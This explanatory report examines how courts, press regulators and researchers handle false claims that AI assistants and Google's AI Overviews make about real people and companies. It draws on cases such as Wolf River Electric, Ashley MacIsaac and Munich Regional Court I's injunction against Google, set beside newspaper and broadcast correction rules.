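# Correcting false claims made by AI systems whose answers are generated afresh for each user

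## Why an AI answer has no single text to correct

A newspaper that prints something false about a person can amend the article and run a notice, and can expect many of the same readers to see it. AI systems such as ChatGPT, and the AI Overviews that Google puts above its search results, also make false statements about real people and companies, but they compose each answer afresh for one user. There is no article to amend, and often only that user sees the answer. Courts, regulators and researchers are now working out what a company owes when its AI system makes a false claim about someone.

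In this report, a claim is a false proposition, which can appear in many wordings. An output is one answer, generated for one user at one moment. The provider is the company that runs the system and can change it. The subject is the person or organisation the claim is about, and a recipient is a user who saw an output containing the claim. A correction duty is any obligation to do something about a claim after the system has made it.

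In the running example, which is invented, an AI assistant sometimes falsely tells people that a court fined a small roofing firm for fraud. When two homeowners ask whether the firm is any good, one gets an answer that mentions the fine and the other gets an answer about slate and gutters. The firm's owner finds out about the claim only because a customer who was about to sign a contract mentions it.

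Customers of Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, cancelled contracts after reading in Google's AI-generated results that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state attorney general over deceptive sales practices, according to *Who pays when AI is wrong?*, a New York Times report reprinted in The Star. The state had never sued the company. Google said it had acted quickly to fix the problem, but a later search still produced a false claim, this time that the company "is also facing a lawsuit" from the attorney general.

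### How an answer comes about

The answers come from a language model, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Training repeatedly adjusts these weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. The weights may well encode facts about particular people, but not as rows that someone can list and check. *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (Binns and Edwards, 2024) contrasts a language model with a lookup table, where an engineer could try every input, find the entries about a person and edit them. A language model accepts any text as input, and a small change in the input can produce a quite different answer.

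The model builds its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The model then predicts the next token from the text so far, including the token just drawn. Suppose the answer so far is "The firm has", and the most likely continuation is "a good reputation", with "been fined" less likely. If the software draws "been fined", the model then has to give a reason for the fine and probably name a court. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) points out that this path dependence is enough to produce inconsistent answers to the same question, even when the context is the same.

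Answers can vary even with the randomness turned off. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, engineers at the AI company Thinking Machines ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, a setting at which the software always picks the most likely token. They got 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and 8 gave it as New York City. The differences came from server load. The number of requests a server processes together affects the order in which it adds numbers. This affects rounding, which occasionally changes which of two close candidates the software picks. Rewritten software made all 1,000 texts identical but ran more slowly.

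A provider could in principle make its system give the same answer to the same input. The roofing firm would still have no fixed text to correct, because the model rarely receives the same input twice.

Many assistants search the web before answering and pass what they find to the model, a step called retrieval. The pages they find vary from one search to the next. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) sent each of 100 queries to Google twice at the same moment, from the same place and type of device. On average, the two AI Overviews shared 66% of all the sources that either one used, compared with 78% for ordinary search results. When one query came from a phone and the other from a desktop, the overviews shared only 55%. Trivial edits to the query, such as writing "what's" for "what is", cut the similarity of sources from 0.69 to 0.49 on a second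 measure, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to the top of the list. The text of the overviews also differed more when their sources differed more.

The provider also adds instructions that the user does not see. Two sets that researchers wrote for experiments, not for any company's product, illustrate what such instructions can do. One, in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), directs the model to adapt examples, emphasis and framing to the user even when the question is purely factual. The other, in *Tailored to you* (2026), directs it to personalise without announcing what it has on file about the user.

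The answer also depends on the question, everything earlier in the conversation, and stored memory. "Is this firm any good?" and "Has this firm ever been in trouble?" can lead to different answers. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail among the things that can shape an answer. Memory can also change the wording of a web search, so two people who type the same question may trigger different searches.

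How much this affects factual answers is less clear. For *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) had 800 users of ChatGPT and Gemini paste identical prompts into their own accounts. When the prompt asked for companies to recommend, Tesla appeared in 93% of answers to plain requests made without a user account and 35% of answers in the users' accounts. One medical question with four possible answers drew all four. These figures don't isolate the effect of memory, because a chat product differs from a bare model in other ways. The researchers also deliberately picked exam questions that the models already answered inconsistently, and the models are now old. In a simulation that tested the effect of chat history more directly, they put other people's chat histories in front of 514 exam questions. For 23% of the questions, GPT-4o mini gave at least one answer that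 ten plain runs had never produced. Some of that will be chance, since ten runs do not exhaust what a model can produce. Still, someone who tests the assistant from a fresh account may miss what a real customer saw.

Two neighbours can type the same question about the roofing firm and get different answers. One has spent the week asking the assistant about contractor scams, so it adds "complaints" to its search, retrieves a page about another roofer, and happens to generate the word "fined". The other has been choosing slates and gets a favourable summary. If the first neighbour sends the firm's owner a link to the conversation, the owner still cannot see what memory contributed, because OpenAI omits that information from shared links. Even the list of sources shown to the user may be incomplete.

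### Where the false claim comes from

The same sentence about a fine can have very different origins, and the origin largely settles whether it will be back tomorrow.

The model may have learned the false claim from its training data, for example from an old forum post that accused the firm of fraud. The claim then persists until the provider changes the model or blocks the claim from its answers. Retrieving other documents does not always override what the model learned. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) includes a category for answers that follow the model's training when they should have followed the retrieved documents.

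The model may also have made the claim up on the spot. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked a model for Kalai's birthday three times and got three different dates, all wrong. Any model that generates text can also be used to classify statements as true or false, and they prove that its rate of false outputs is at least roughly twice its error rate at classifying. Arbitrary facts like birthdays follow no pattern that would help the model classify them. So if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there only once, a model that has completed only its first stage of training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every document it trained on was true. Later training could teach it to admit ignorance, but most of the tests that developers optimise for reward a guess over "I don't know".

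A small roofing firm is an obvious candidate for invented claims because hardly anyone has written about it. A particular invention usually disappears when the system generates a new answer, but the system still lacks information about the firm, so it may invent a bankruptcy instead of a fine. If "fined for fraud" is a very likely guess about contractors in general, however, that claim will recur as persistently as one the system learned in training.

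A third origin of false claims is a bad page that the search finds. Grossman and colleagues recorded an AI Overview that named Jake Paul the winner of a boxing match against Anthony Joshua hours before the match began. It cited several sources, but only one, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account, made the claim. Errors like this last as long as the page stays up and the search keeps finding it, and changing the model's weights would not remove the page.

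Sometimes every source page is correct, but the AI system confuses two people who share a name or surname. A First Nation north of Halifax cancelled a concert by the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac after an AI Overview described him as a convicted sex offender. In a Canadian Press report that CKOM carried in May 2026, MacIsaac says the material came from articles about another man in the region with the same surname. Binns and Edwards mention Jeffrey Battle, an aerospace professor to whom a system attributed the crimes of a convicted terrorist with the same name. No web page needs correcting in such cases, and the mix-up can return whenever a search brings up both people.

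Finally, the user may supply the claim by asking, "Since that roofer got fined for fraud, can I have my deposit back?" *OP-Bench* (2026) tests assistants with such questions, including one in which an electric-car engineer assumes that electric cars never produce emissions. If the assistant accepts the premise, the claim stays for the rest of that conversation and then disappears, unless the memory feature has stored it. A stored claim can resurface weeks later, but only for that user.

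The owner of the roofing firm cannot tell from a screenshot which of these origins the claim has. Links help only partly, because much of an answer may have none. In 274 Gemini answers recommending products, *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) found that the median share of text with a citation attached was 39%.

### What a printed correction takes for granted

A newspaper's correction relies on a fixed, dated text. The paper also knows what it printed, has a fair idea of who reads it, and has a shared place to print the notice. How many of these conditions hold for AI output depends on where the output appeared.

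| | Private chat answer | Search summary | Chatbot reply posted publicly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed text | No | No, though many people may see similar wording | Yes, for that reply |
| Known readership | One user per output, but nobody has a list of those who got the claim | Many searchers, strangers to one another | Roughly, the followers of the thread |
| Shared place for a notice | None | The results page, for those who search again | The same thread |
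| Date | A different one for each output | A different one for each output | Yes |
| Publisher knows what it said | Only if it keeps a log and searches it | Only if it keeps a log and searches it | Yes, once someone looks |

False claims are hardest to correct in private chats. The provider may store a log of questions and outputs, but no editor has read it, and the subject of a false claim has no access to it.

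Search summaries look more like publishing, but their wording still changes. Grossman and colleagues found AI Overviews on 51.5% of a representative set of real queries, above the ordinary results. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) describes a ruling that resulted from overviews linking two publishers to scams. James Keene, an author who is suing Google, alleges that in May 2025 its overviews described him as serving life without parole, first for multiple convictions and then for murdering three women. He alleges that in June 2026 they described him as serving that sentence in Butner, North Carolina. *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) sets out these allegations from the court filing. If they are right, a notice quoting the 2025 wording would not have covered the 2026 wording.

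Even a single Google results page can give two answers to the same search. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) compared the AI Overview with the featured snippet, an extract from a web page, in 322 searches about pregnancy and baby care. The two were inconsistent in 32.3% of cases, mostly over numbers or conditions; direct contradictions made up only 1.8%.

Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query* reports a marketing firm's test in which the same prompt almost never produced the same list of brands twice. The share of answers that included a given brand was more consistent. This suggests that the roofing firm would do better to measure how often the claim appears than to search for the text that contains it.

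Public replies, such as those that xAI's chatbot Grok posts in threads on the social network X, are the AI answers most like newspaper articles, because the provider can delete them or post a correction beneath them. But the same system can repeat a false claim in another thread an hour later.

False claims also spread from one of these settings to another. The Star describes Reddit posts that cited Google's false results about Wolf River, and competitors who raised the supposed lawsuit with potential clients. The activist Robby Starbuck found false statements from Meta's AI in an image on X. Once someone has copied an output, the copy is a fixed text, but the provider cannot edit it.

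### Four possible duties

For a newspaper, one printed notice does several jobs at once. For an AI provider the jobs come apart, and a correction duty could include any or all of them:

- Stop the claim. The provider changes something so that the assistant no longer produces the claim about the fine, in any wording. Binns and Edwards think this is what most subjects want, more than damages: that strangers stop hearing the falsehood.
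- Tell recipients. The provider finds the users who saw the claim and tells them it is false.
- Tell the public. The provider posts a notice where anyone can read it, including people who heard about the fine from a neighbour.
- Keep a record. The provider writes down what the claim was, when it appeared and what it did about it, in a form that outsiders can consult.

Doing one of these does not accomplish the others. If the assistant invented the fine once and never repeats it, there is nothing to stop, but one homeowner still believes it and has hired somebody else. If the claim comes from a bad page that thousands of searches turn up, stopping it is urgent, but tracing each reader may be hopeless. According to CKOM, MacIsaac complained that Google never contacted him, apologised or issued a retraction, and a silent technical fix would not have addressed any of that.

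Most people have never heard the false claim that the roofing firm committed fraud, and a prominent public denial would introduce them to it. A record carries less of that risk because few people read one unprompted, and it matters most when the claim comes back. Without a record, the second version of the Wolf River story looks like a new mistake, and the company has to start its complaint over.

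## What press regulators require after a published error

Newspapers have worked under correction rules for decades, and under those rules deleting an error does not count as correcting it. Most of Britain's national papers are contractual members of the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), a regulator that enforces the Editors' Code (Editors' Code of Practice Committee, 2026). The Code's accuracy clause requires publishers to correct significant inaccuracies "promptly and with due prominence", and to apologise where appropriate. Due prominence means the correction must be adequately visible, given the error.

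Other codes differ in the details. The *Standards Code* on presscouncils.eu reproduces a version of the code of Impress, a smaller British regulator, in which due prominence "should normally be equal prominence". The German Press Council's *Publizistische Grundsätze (Pressekodex)* (2025) requires a publication to correct a false report without delay and on its own initiative. The correction must refer to the earlier report, and online the publisher must link the two. The publisher must also file the correction with the personal data it holds on the subject, and keep it for as long as it keeps the data. A reporter who later looks up the roofing firm should find the correction along with the story.

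These regulators have already dealt with AI text in newspapers. The German code extends a publisher's responsibility to artificially generated content, and Steigenberger of IPSO takes the same position in *Does AI-generated content change editorial standards?*. Impress' *The Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that a human editor must always review AI-generated news before publication. No provider could have an editor review every chatbot answer before a user sees it. The codes also don't bind OpenAI or Google, since they apply only to publishers that have signed up. They are still the most developed rules for deciding what a correction should look like.

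### A ruling about the firm next door

The dispute in IPSO's *02252-25 Think Signs Ltd v bournemouthecho.co.uk* (2026) resembles the roofing firm's. In June 2025 the Bournemouth Echo reported that the tax authority, HMRC, had named two local employers, one of them Think Wraps Ltd, for failing to pay the minimum wage. The article's photograph showed the premises of Think Wraps and, next door, those of Think Signs Ltd, a separate company with the same owners. The paper also put the photograph on Facebook, as a post and as a story (which normally disappears after a day), with the caption "Two businesses named and shamed for not paying minimum wage".

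Think Signs complained, and the paper took down the photograph and the Facebook story the same day. It later offered to add a clarification at the foot of the article. Think Signs objected that the article was behind a paywall, so many people who had seen the picture on Facebook would never see the clarification. The paper then offered to lift the paywall.

IPSO's committee cleared the article because the text named the right firms, and the committee considers a picture together with the whole text, even when non-subscribers can see only part of it. But it judged the Facebook items by themselves, and they gave the impression that Think Signs had underpaid its staff. The committee held that removing significantly misleading material is not enough without a correction, which the Echo had never offered on Facebook.

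The committee ordered two corrections, one as a Facebook post that stays on the page indefinitely and one as a Facebook story. Each had to acknowledge the misleading photograph and state that HMRC had not said that Think Signs had failed to pay the minimum wage. Each also had to mention the upheld ruling, in wording agreed with IPSO beforehand. The remedy's weakness was delay, as IPSO did not conclude the complaint until 2 December, almost six months after the original posts appeared.

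By this standard, Google's quick fix in the Wolf River case was at best half a remedy. The ruling is also relevant if providers argue that a false AI Overview does no harm because the links beneath it lead to accurate pages. Someone who reads only the summary is in much the same position as someone who saw only the Facebook post.

A correction also requires the publisher to know the truth. In IPSO's *02104-25 Fraser v Telegraph.co.uk* (2026), the Telegraph had described a family's troubles with private school fees, and a reader doubted that the family existed. The paper withdrew the article after seven hours and later apologised, saying that it could not verify the details. IPSO decided that no correction could repair the article, because nobody could tell readers what the true facts were. It instead ordered the paper to publish an account of the ruling, known as an adjudication, with a link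 in the top half of its homepage for 24 hours. An AI provider will often be in the same position. For example, it can establish that its system mentioned a fine without knowing whether any court imposed one. It could still tell people that it has no basis for the claim.

### Due prominence when each output had one reader

IPSO's *Due prominence in printed media* (2022) lists seven factors the regulator may weigh. Three of them, the error's position in the publication and its prominence and extent within the article, have little relevance to a private chat. The other four apply reasonably well: the seriousness of the breach, its consequences, the public interest in remedying it, and what the publisher has already done about it.

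In the print cases, corrections had to appear where readers would look. When The Press and Journal offered to correct a page-three error on page five or six, IPSO required the correction on page three or further forward, and on the homepage as well. Woman's Own had to mention its apology on the cover, in type as large as the original sub-headline. Online, IPSO's *Due Prominence in Digital Media* generally requires a correction on the same platform as the error, so an error in an Instagram Story should be corrected in a Story. A footnote may be enough if the publisher has amended the article, but a deleted article will usually need a standalone correction.

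A note in the saved conversation would be a fairly natural way to apply the same-platform rule to a chat answer, since that conversation is often the only place where the output still exists. The note would work like the footnote. It would also meet the "equal prominence" standard, because ordinarily only the recipient opens the conversation, so the same person would see the error and the correction. The difficulty is finding the conversation that contains the error.

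Search summaries might need something closer to the German Press Council (Deutscher Presserat)'s rule on reprimands, its most severe sanction. Under changes the Council announced in *Rügenabdruck an Online-Erfordernisse angepasst* (2016), an online publisher must tell anyone who opens the offending article about the reprimand. It may stop after 30 days if it has amended the article. Google could similarly show a notice for 30 days to anyone who searches for the roofing firm.

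But that notice would mostly reach the wrong people. Suppose 400 people look up the firm each month and one summary in twenty mentions the fine, so about 20 people see the claim. A notice shown the next month would go to 400 searchers, nearly all of whom had never seen the claim, because few people look up a roofer every month. The relevant readership is therefore the people who received the claim. Counting everyone who uses the assistant would make any correction look either hopeless or grossly excessive.

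However, a breach that reached few people can still warrant a substantial remedy. IPSO once ordered the Halifax Courier to put the headline of an adjudication on its front page even though the paper had published no story. A reporter had exposed a confidential source by calling her employer, and she lost her job. A sufficiently serious false claim by an AI system could also justify a public notice, but the person it concerns should have a say. The German council can waive publication of a reprimand where the affected person needs protection, and a roofer falsely accused of fraud who doesn't want the accusation repeated in a headline has a good case for the same treatment.

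Promptness is harder to apply to AI systems. The Telegraph's apology came 24 days after the article, and the paper blamed an internal investigation that included nine interviews. IPSO found against it on other grounds without settling whether 24 days was prompt. A newspaper's delay can be counted from the publication date, but an AI system publishes a claim anew each time it repeats it, and the provider may not know about any of the repetitions until someone complains. It seems sensible to count from the complaint and to set a shorter deadline for blocking the claim than for telling recipients. Twenty-four days would be too slow for a homeowner choosing a roofer this week, and the provider can lift a temporary block if the claim proves true.

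### Replies and retractions

A right of reply lets people answer what was published about them in their own words. The Editors' Code requires a fair opportunity to reply to significant inaccuracies "when reasonably called for". German state press laws give anyone affected by a factual statement a legal right to a counterstatement, printed in the same part of the paper and in the same type, and they do not have to prove that the original was false. In the United States, the Supreme Court struck down a Florida right-of-reply law for newspapers in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), holding that the government may not dictate what editors print.

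An AI provider could attach the roofing firm's statement to answers about the firm. The provider would then not have to decide who is right, but a roofer whom a court had actually fined would get the same privilege. Showing the statement under every answer about the firm would also spread the accusation. To show it only under answers that mention the fine, the system would need to recognise the claim in any wording, and a system that can do that could leave the claim out. A reply is therefore most useful where the facts are in dispute.

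Many American states have retraction statutes, which can reduce the damages publishers owe if they correct a false statement. California's applies to news publications and broadcasters. The subject of the statement must demand a correction within 20 days of learning of it. If the publisher runs one within three weeks of the demand, in substantially as conspicuous a manner as the original, the subject can recover only specific financial losses. An AI provider may well fall outside that statute.

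The Uniform Correction or Clarification of Defamation Act is broader. The Uniform Law Commission, a body that drafts model laws for the states, approved it in 1993. North Dakota and Washington have adopted it, and Texas has a modified version. It covers electronic transmissions as well as print, and it works in steps:

1. The subject asks for a correction, identifying the false statement. Someone who makes no good-faith attempt to do so within 90 days of learning of it can recover only provable economic loss.
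2. The publisher has 45 days from the request to publish a correction.
3. The correction must be reasonably likely to reach substantially the same audience as the original.
4. If it meets these conditions, the subject can recover only provable economic loss, as reduced by the correction.

The bargain suits small firms better than it may first appear, because cancelled contracts are economic loss and Wolf River could still claim for them. AI answers fit the audience test badly. A newspaper passes by printing the correction in a later issue, which an assistant doesn't have. If no later issue will appear in time and the parties cannot agree on another medium, the Act falls back on the newspaper with the largest circulation in the region. If only 20 homeowners had read the claim in private, a correction there could damage the person's reputation further by telling many more people about it.

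### Broadcasting, where the error also vanishes

Television programmes used to disappear as they aired, so the law made broadcasters keep copies. Section 334 of the *Communications Act 2003* requires every British broadcasting licence to make the holder keep recordings of its programmes and give them to the regulator, Ofcom, on request. The licence sets how long recordings must be kept, up to 90 days for television and 42 days for radio.

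Ofcom cannot judge a complaint without recordings, so it treats a failure to keep them as a significant breach that can lead to a fine. Ofcom's *Retention and production of recordings* (2022) requires the recording to capture the output as broadcast, and a copy from a studio computer does not comply. The equivalent for an AI provider would be a log of the answer as the user saw it, with its links and after any output filtering, because the model's raw text might contain a claim that the filter removed.

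Broadcasting's time periods would not suit AI systems. Complainants now have 20 working days from the broadcast, according to RadioToday's *Ofcom updates broadcast licence breach procedures for radio and TV*, so a complaint should arrive before the recording is due for deletion. That timetable depends on the subject or another viewer noticing quickly, but the roofing firm's owner may not hear of the claim until months later. Longer retention would help the owner but would raise a privacy problem that broadcasting never had, because an AI log contains the private questions of everyone who used the system.

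The *Communications Act 2003, Section 236* (2003) also lets Ofcom direct a licensed television service to broadcast a correction, a statement of Ofcom's findings or both, in the form and at the time Ofcom chooses. Ofcom can also forbid a repeat of the programme. The service has a right to make its case first. Ofcom's *Decision* (2026) on Loveworld Limited combined such a direction with a £200,000 penalty after the company's programme made potentially harmful claims about vaccination.

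Ofcom found that a documentary shown on BBC2 at 21:00 on Monday 17 February 2025 was materially misleading because it failed to disclose its narrator's family background. Ofcom's *Decision* (2025) required the BBC to broadcast the findings in the same slot, on BBC2 at 21:00 on Monday 17 November. Using the same slot is a reasonable guess at how to reach the same audience, although the nine-month delay makes it less reliable. The programme had also been available for two days on iPlayer, the BBC's on-demand service, but the direction covered only BBC2. iPlayer viewers are much more like users of an AI assistant, because they watch alone at times they choose, and no broadcast slot will reach them all again.

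### When Apple's alerts misreported the BBC

Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features, reached British iPhones in December 2024. One feature condensed several notifications from an app into a single line under the app's name and logo. That month, an alert marked BBC News read "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, who was accused of murdering the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, had not shot himself, and the BBC had never reported that he had. In January 2025, further summaries under the BBC's name said that the darts player Luke Littler had won a world championship final he had not yet played, and that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay. The Nadal summary was based on a story about a different tennis player.

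The BBC could complain to Apple and report publicly that the alerts were false. Its original notifications were accurate, so it had no error of its own to correct. It could not edit the summaries or see which phones had shown them, and a correction sent through its own app might have gone through the same summariser.

On 6 January, Apple said an update would make clearer when a summary came from Apple Intelligence. Such a label identifies the source of a summary but not the errors in it. Ten days later, Apple suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps in a test version of its software, and it extended the suspension to the public release later that month. The suspension stopped accurate summaries as well as false ones. Neither step included a correction for people who had seen the false Mangione alert. Apple later restored news summaries as an option, with a warning that they may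 change the meaning of headlines.

A company can switch off a feature that is an extra, but an assistant that answers questions about the news is the product itself. Such assistants often made errors when public broadcasters tested them. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (October 2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC organised 22 public service media organisations in 18 countries. In May and June 2025, these organisations put a shared set of news questions, in 14 languages, to consumer versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists rated about 3,000 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of fact from opinion.

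Forty-five percent of the answers had at least one significant problem. The most common were serious sourcing faults, such as missing or misleading attributions, which affected 31%. Major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information, affected 20%. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers.

The raters worked for organisations with a stake in how assistants use their journalism, and providers have since replaced the models. The 45% figure also includes problems such as missing sources, which defame nobody, so it is not a rate of false claims about people. But even at the 20% rate, or a fraction of it, errors would overwhelm a procedure that takes six months to deal with one photograph. This is a reason to look for a duty that applies before the error.

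### A legal duty to tell the truth

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, propose such a duty. They worry most about what they call careless speech, meaning confident answers with small inaccuracies, oversimplifications or biased selections of sources, which gradually degrade what a society knows. They worry less about outright inventions, such as the roofer's fine, because these are easier to spot. They find that EU law imposes few duties to tell the truth, and mostly on particular sectors, professions or state bodies. They point to a German case that held Google liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions as the most promising legal route.

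The proposed duty would require providers of general-purpose models, and of commercial products built on them, to minimise careless speech, align their systems with "ground truth" (reliable reference information), and design them around a range of representative sources. Wachter and colleagues want open, democratic processes to guide this work.

One free-expression objection is that a law requiring true answers would need someone to define truth on contested questions, and a government with that power could use it against inconvenient answers. American courts would be especially wary. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals and declined to hold that falsehood alone removes constitutional protection. Providers might also respond by refusing to discuss anything controversial. Democratic processes and plural sources reduce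 the danger of an official line, but a body still has to decide when a provider has fallen short. The press codes largely avoid this problem because they require corrections only for significant inaccuracies and leave editors free to be partisan. For example, IPSO could decide whether HMRC had named Think Signs without a general theory of truth.

The other objection is feasibility, and Wachter and colleagues concede much of it. They write that most technical fixes come after the fact and can only partly reduce careless speech, and that a complete fix would need an exhaustive, widely accepted body of knowledge to check against. The proof by Kalai and colleagues supports a similar conclusion for obscure facts, at least for models that have completed only their first stage of training. A duty never to err would therefore be impossible to meet, and a duty to minimise errors, though possible,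 is hard to enforce when, as Wachter and colleagues acknowledge, the harms are difficult to measure.

Such a duty might well make invented fines rarer. But it concerns how providers design their systems, and a provider could meet it while its assistant still occasionally told a homeowner, falsely, that a court had fined the firm. The firm's owner would then need a remedy for that particular claim.

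## What courts have ordered over false AI claims

The owner of the roofing firm could go to court. German courts have ordered AI companies to stop repeating false claims, and American courts are deciding when such companies owe damages. None of the courts discussed here has ordered a company to tell earlier readers that a claim was false.

The most detailed ruling concerns the two publishers that Google's AI Overviews linked to scams. Munich Regional Court I (2026) decided the case on 28 May 2026. Its judgment describes overviews from before and after the publishers complained, so it gives a good idea of what a court can do about text that keeps changing.

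### From the first search to the injunction

One publisher sells the books and magazines of its 12 imprints through an online shop called Verlagshaus24. The other, GeraMond, is one of its companies. On 20 January 2026, someone searched Google for the shop's name and "Betrugsmasche" ("scam"), a word Google's autocomplete suggested after the name. The overview began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. The shop supposedly tricked people into subscriptions, kept demanding money from customers who had paid, and often changed its name to make itself hard to trace.

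A second search on 26 January produced a different text. It also began with "Yes", but the accusation was now that the shop billed people for "Premium Gold packages" after phone calls they could not remember. Both overviews cited a law firm's article warning about another business. The article did not mention the publishers, so this looks like another case of an AI system merging two names.

The complaint then went as follows:

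- On 2 February, the publishers' lawyers sent Google a letter demanding that it stop, and emailed a copy. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address and pointed to an online form. The lawyers submitted the complaint again through the form.
- On 10 February, a search still produced an overview that was similar in its main points.
- On 24 February, Google asked for more information.
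- Some time before the ruling, the overviews changed. The new ones warned readers not to confuse the publisher with a dubious firm mentioned in similar contexts.

The new overviews contradicted the claim rather than just omitting it. Google argued that it had therefore met any duty to check, that the claim was no longer at risk of being repeated, and that the matter was no longer urgent.

The court treated the variation in Google's AI overviews, which Google had offered as a defence, as a reason for an injunction. German courts presume that someone who has made an unlawful statement may make it again, and the usual way to rebut the presumption is to sign an undertaking to pay a penalty for any repetition. Google had not signed one, and if overviews varied as Google said, no one could safely rule out that its algorithms would repeat the old claims.

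This seems right, because a correct answer in April proves little about the answers in June, and an undertaking puts the risk that the false claim will return on the company that can reduce it. But it is also strict, because even a provider that had fixed the problem thoroughly would struggle to prove it.

### What the order covers

The injunction lists eight claims that Google may not make about the first publisher and seven about the second. The court can fine Google up to €250,000 for each breach and order the detention of its managers if the company doesn't pay. Google had objected that the request was too vague because it did not specify the search terms. The court replied that search terms were unnecessary because the order reproduces the two overviews and prohibits the claims "as shown below", which makes it clear enough what Google must not say.

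The Munich order applies to the claim itself, whatever question prompts it. An order limited to the query "Verlagshaus24 Betrugsmasche" would have left Google free to make the same accusation to anyone who typed "Is Verlagshaus24 legit?".

It is less clear how far the order reaches beyond the wording in the two screenshots. German courts generally read an injunction as covering statements that are the same in substance, so a reworded accusation about subscription traps should count as a breach, but a new accusation, such as forging signatures, would not. Sentences such as "some customers report trouble cancelling" fall between the two, and the parties would have to argue over them when the publishers tried to enforce the order.

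The court refused to ban two further claims. One was that the publishers work with a particular debt collector. Under German law, the speaker must show that a factual claim is true if it could seriously damage someone's reputation, and Google had failed to do so for the serious accusations. The debt collector claim was not that damaging, because many respectable firms use debt collectors. The publishers therefore had to show that it was false, and their sworn statement did not address it.

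The other was that the publishers sell subscriptions in a dubious way and collect debts. According to the judges, neither overview contained this, and it was at most a conclusion readers might draw. This is odd, because the first overview, which the judgment reproduces, ends by warning of a well-known scam that does those things. Perhaps the judges thought the sentence described the scam and not the publishers. Either way, complainants are better off tying each claim to the words of a particular output.

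The order does nothing for people who read the January overviews and took their business elsewhere, and it does not require Google to find out how many people saw the claims. The publishers won a prohibition, the first of the four possible duties. They did not ask for the other three, and a German civil court cannot award more than the parties request. German law recognises a right to have a false statement of fact retracted, but claimants generally have to pursue it in full proceedings, not in an application for interim relief like this one.

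### Why Google had to answer for the overview

A German claimant can seek an injunction against anyone who causes an unlawful interference, even without fault. The law distinguishes between people who interfere directly, for example by making a statement, and those who merely contribute to someone else's interference. Search engines have long been in the second group. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice held that a search engine must act only when it learns of an obvious violation, because search engines cannot check the whole web and the web would be unusable without them.

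Munich Regional Court I put Google in the first group. The overview answered the question in its own words, under its own headings, and added advice on what to do. More importantly, it contained claims that appeared on none of the pages it linked to. Google had introduced the AI system, and only Google could influence its algorithms. The judges also thought the reasons for treating search engines leniently did not apply to overviews, because people can navigate the web with a list of links, so an overview may be convenient but is not essential.

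Google replied that users can follow the links and know not to trust AI text blindly. The judges compared such users to people who read only the front page of a newspaper. If a headline makes sense by itself, its publisher is liable for it even when the article inside is accurate. The judges added that an overview would be of little use if everyone had to check every link. IPSO reasoned similarly about the Facebook photograph of Think Signs.

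The court's most persuasive argument is that nobody would otherwise be answerable for the claim. The publishers could not sue the law firm, because its article never mentioned them. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, it would not be answerable either, because this violation became clear only after some checking.

This argument is weaker when a web page does make the false claim, because the subject can then take action against the page. The court's ruling partly covers that case too. Google had pointed to customer reviews that complained about poor service and about subscriptions that were paid for but not delivered. The court held that Google had made such complaints its own by rewriting them as statements of fact, and that reviews by unknown users did not prove them true.

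The judges left open whether a provider must check an overview before anyone complains. They said one might consider a duty that starts with a notice, but Google had been notified by email and through its own form. It could then have compared the overview with the cited pages without contacting anyone, but it did not. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's commentary, suggests that this part of the judgment may matter more to search companies than the question of whose statement an overview is. That is plausible, because a provider can accept responsibility for its outputs and still not know what it has to do when a complaint arrives.

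### Other German courts

Four days after the Munich ruling, Berlin Regional Court II (2026) took a very different view of the same product. It rejected a perfume company's application to stop Google from naming the company's brands when people asked for "scent twins", which are cheap imitations of well-known perfumes. The court held that a reasonably attentive user recognises an overview as a new format for search results and doesn't expect Google to create content of its own. It also held that Google does not steer what the overview contains, because this depends on what third parties have published.

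The two rulings conflict on how users understand an overview and on how much control Google has. But the Berlin court was deciding whether Google had "used" a trademark, which requires a company to use the sign in its own commercial communication. Defamation has no such requirement. The facts also differed, since web pages did compare the imitations with the brands, whereas no page connected the Munich publishers with the scams. And the perfume company had expressly said that its case was not about Google's failure to act after a notice. The Berlin ruling is therefore less worrying for the roofing firm's owner than the headlines might suggest.

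The courts did agree that the requests were specific enough. In Berlin, Google again objected that the request was too vague, this time because it omitted the links beside the overviews. The court accepted the request because the company suing Google wanted the brand mentions banned whatever their source, even though the court noted that nobody can reliably reproduce the answers.

Grünecker prefers the Berlin approach and warns that treating every generated answer as the provider's own statement could encourage overly restrictive moderation. Vetrugno, by contrast, sees the Munich ruling as part of a convergence among German courts in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*. One decision in that group, issued by the Higher Regional Court in Hamm on 12 May 2026, rests on unfair-competition law. The Hamm judges allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court,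 which could then address the question.

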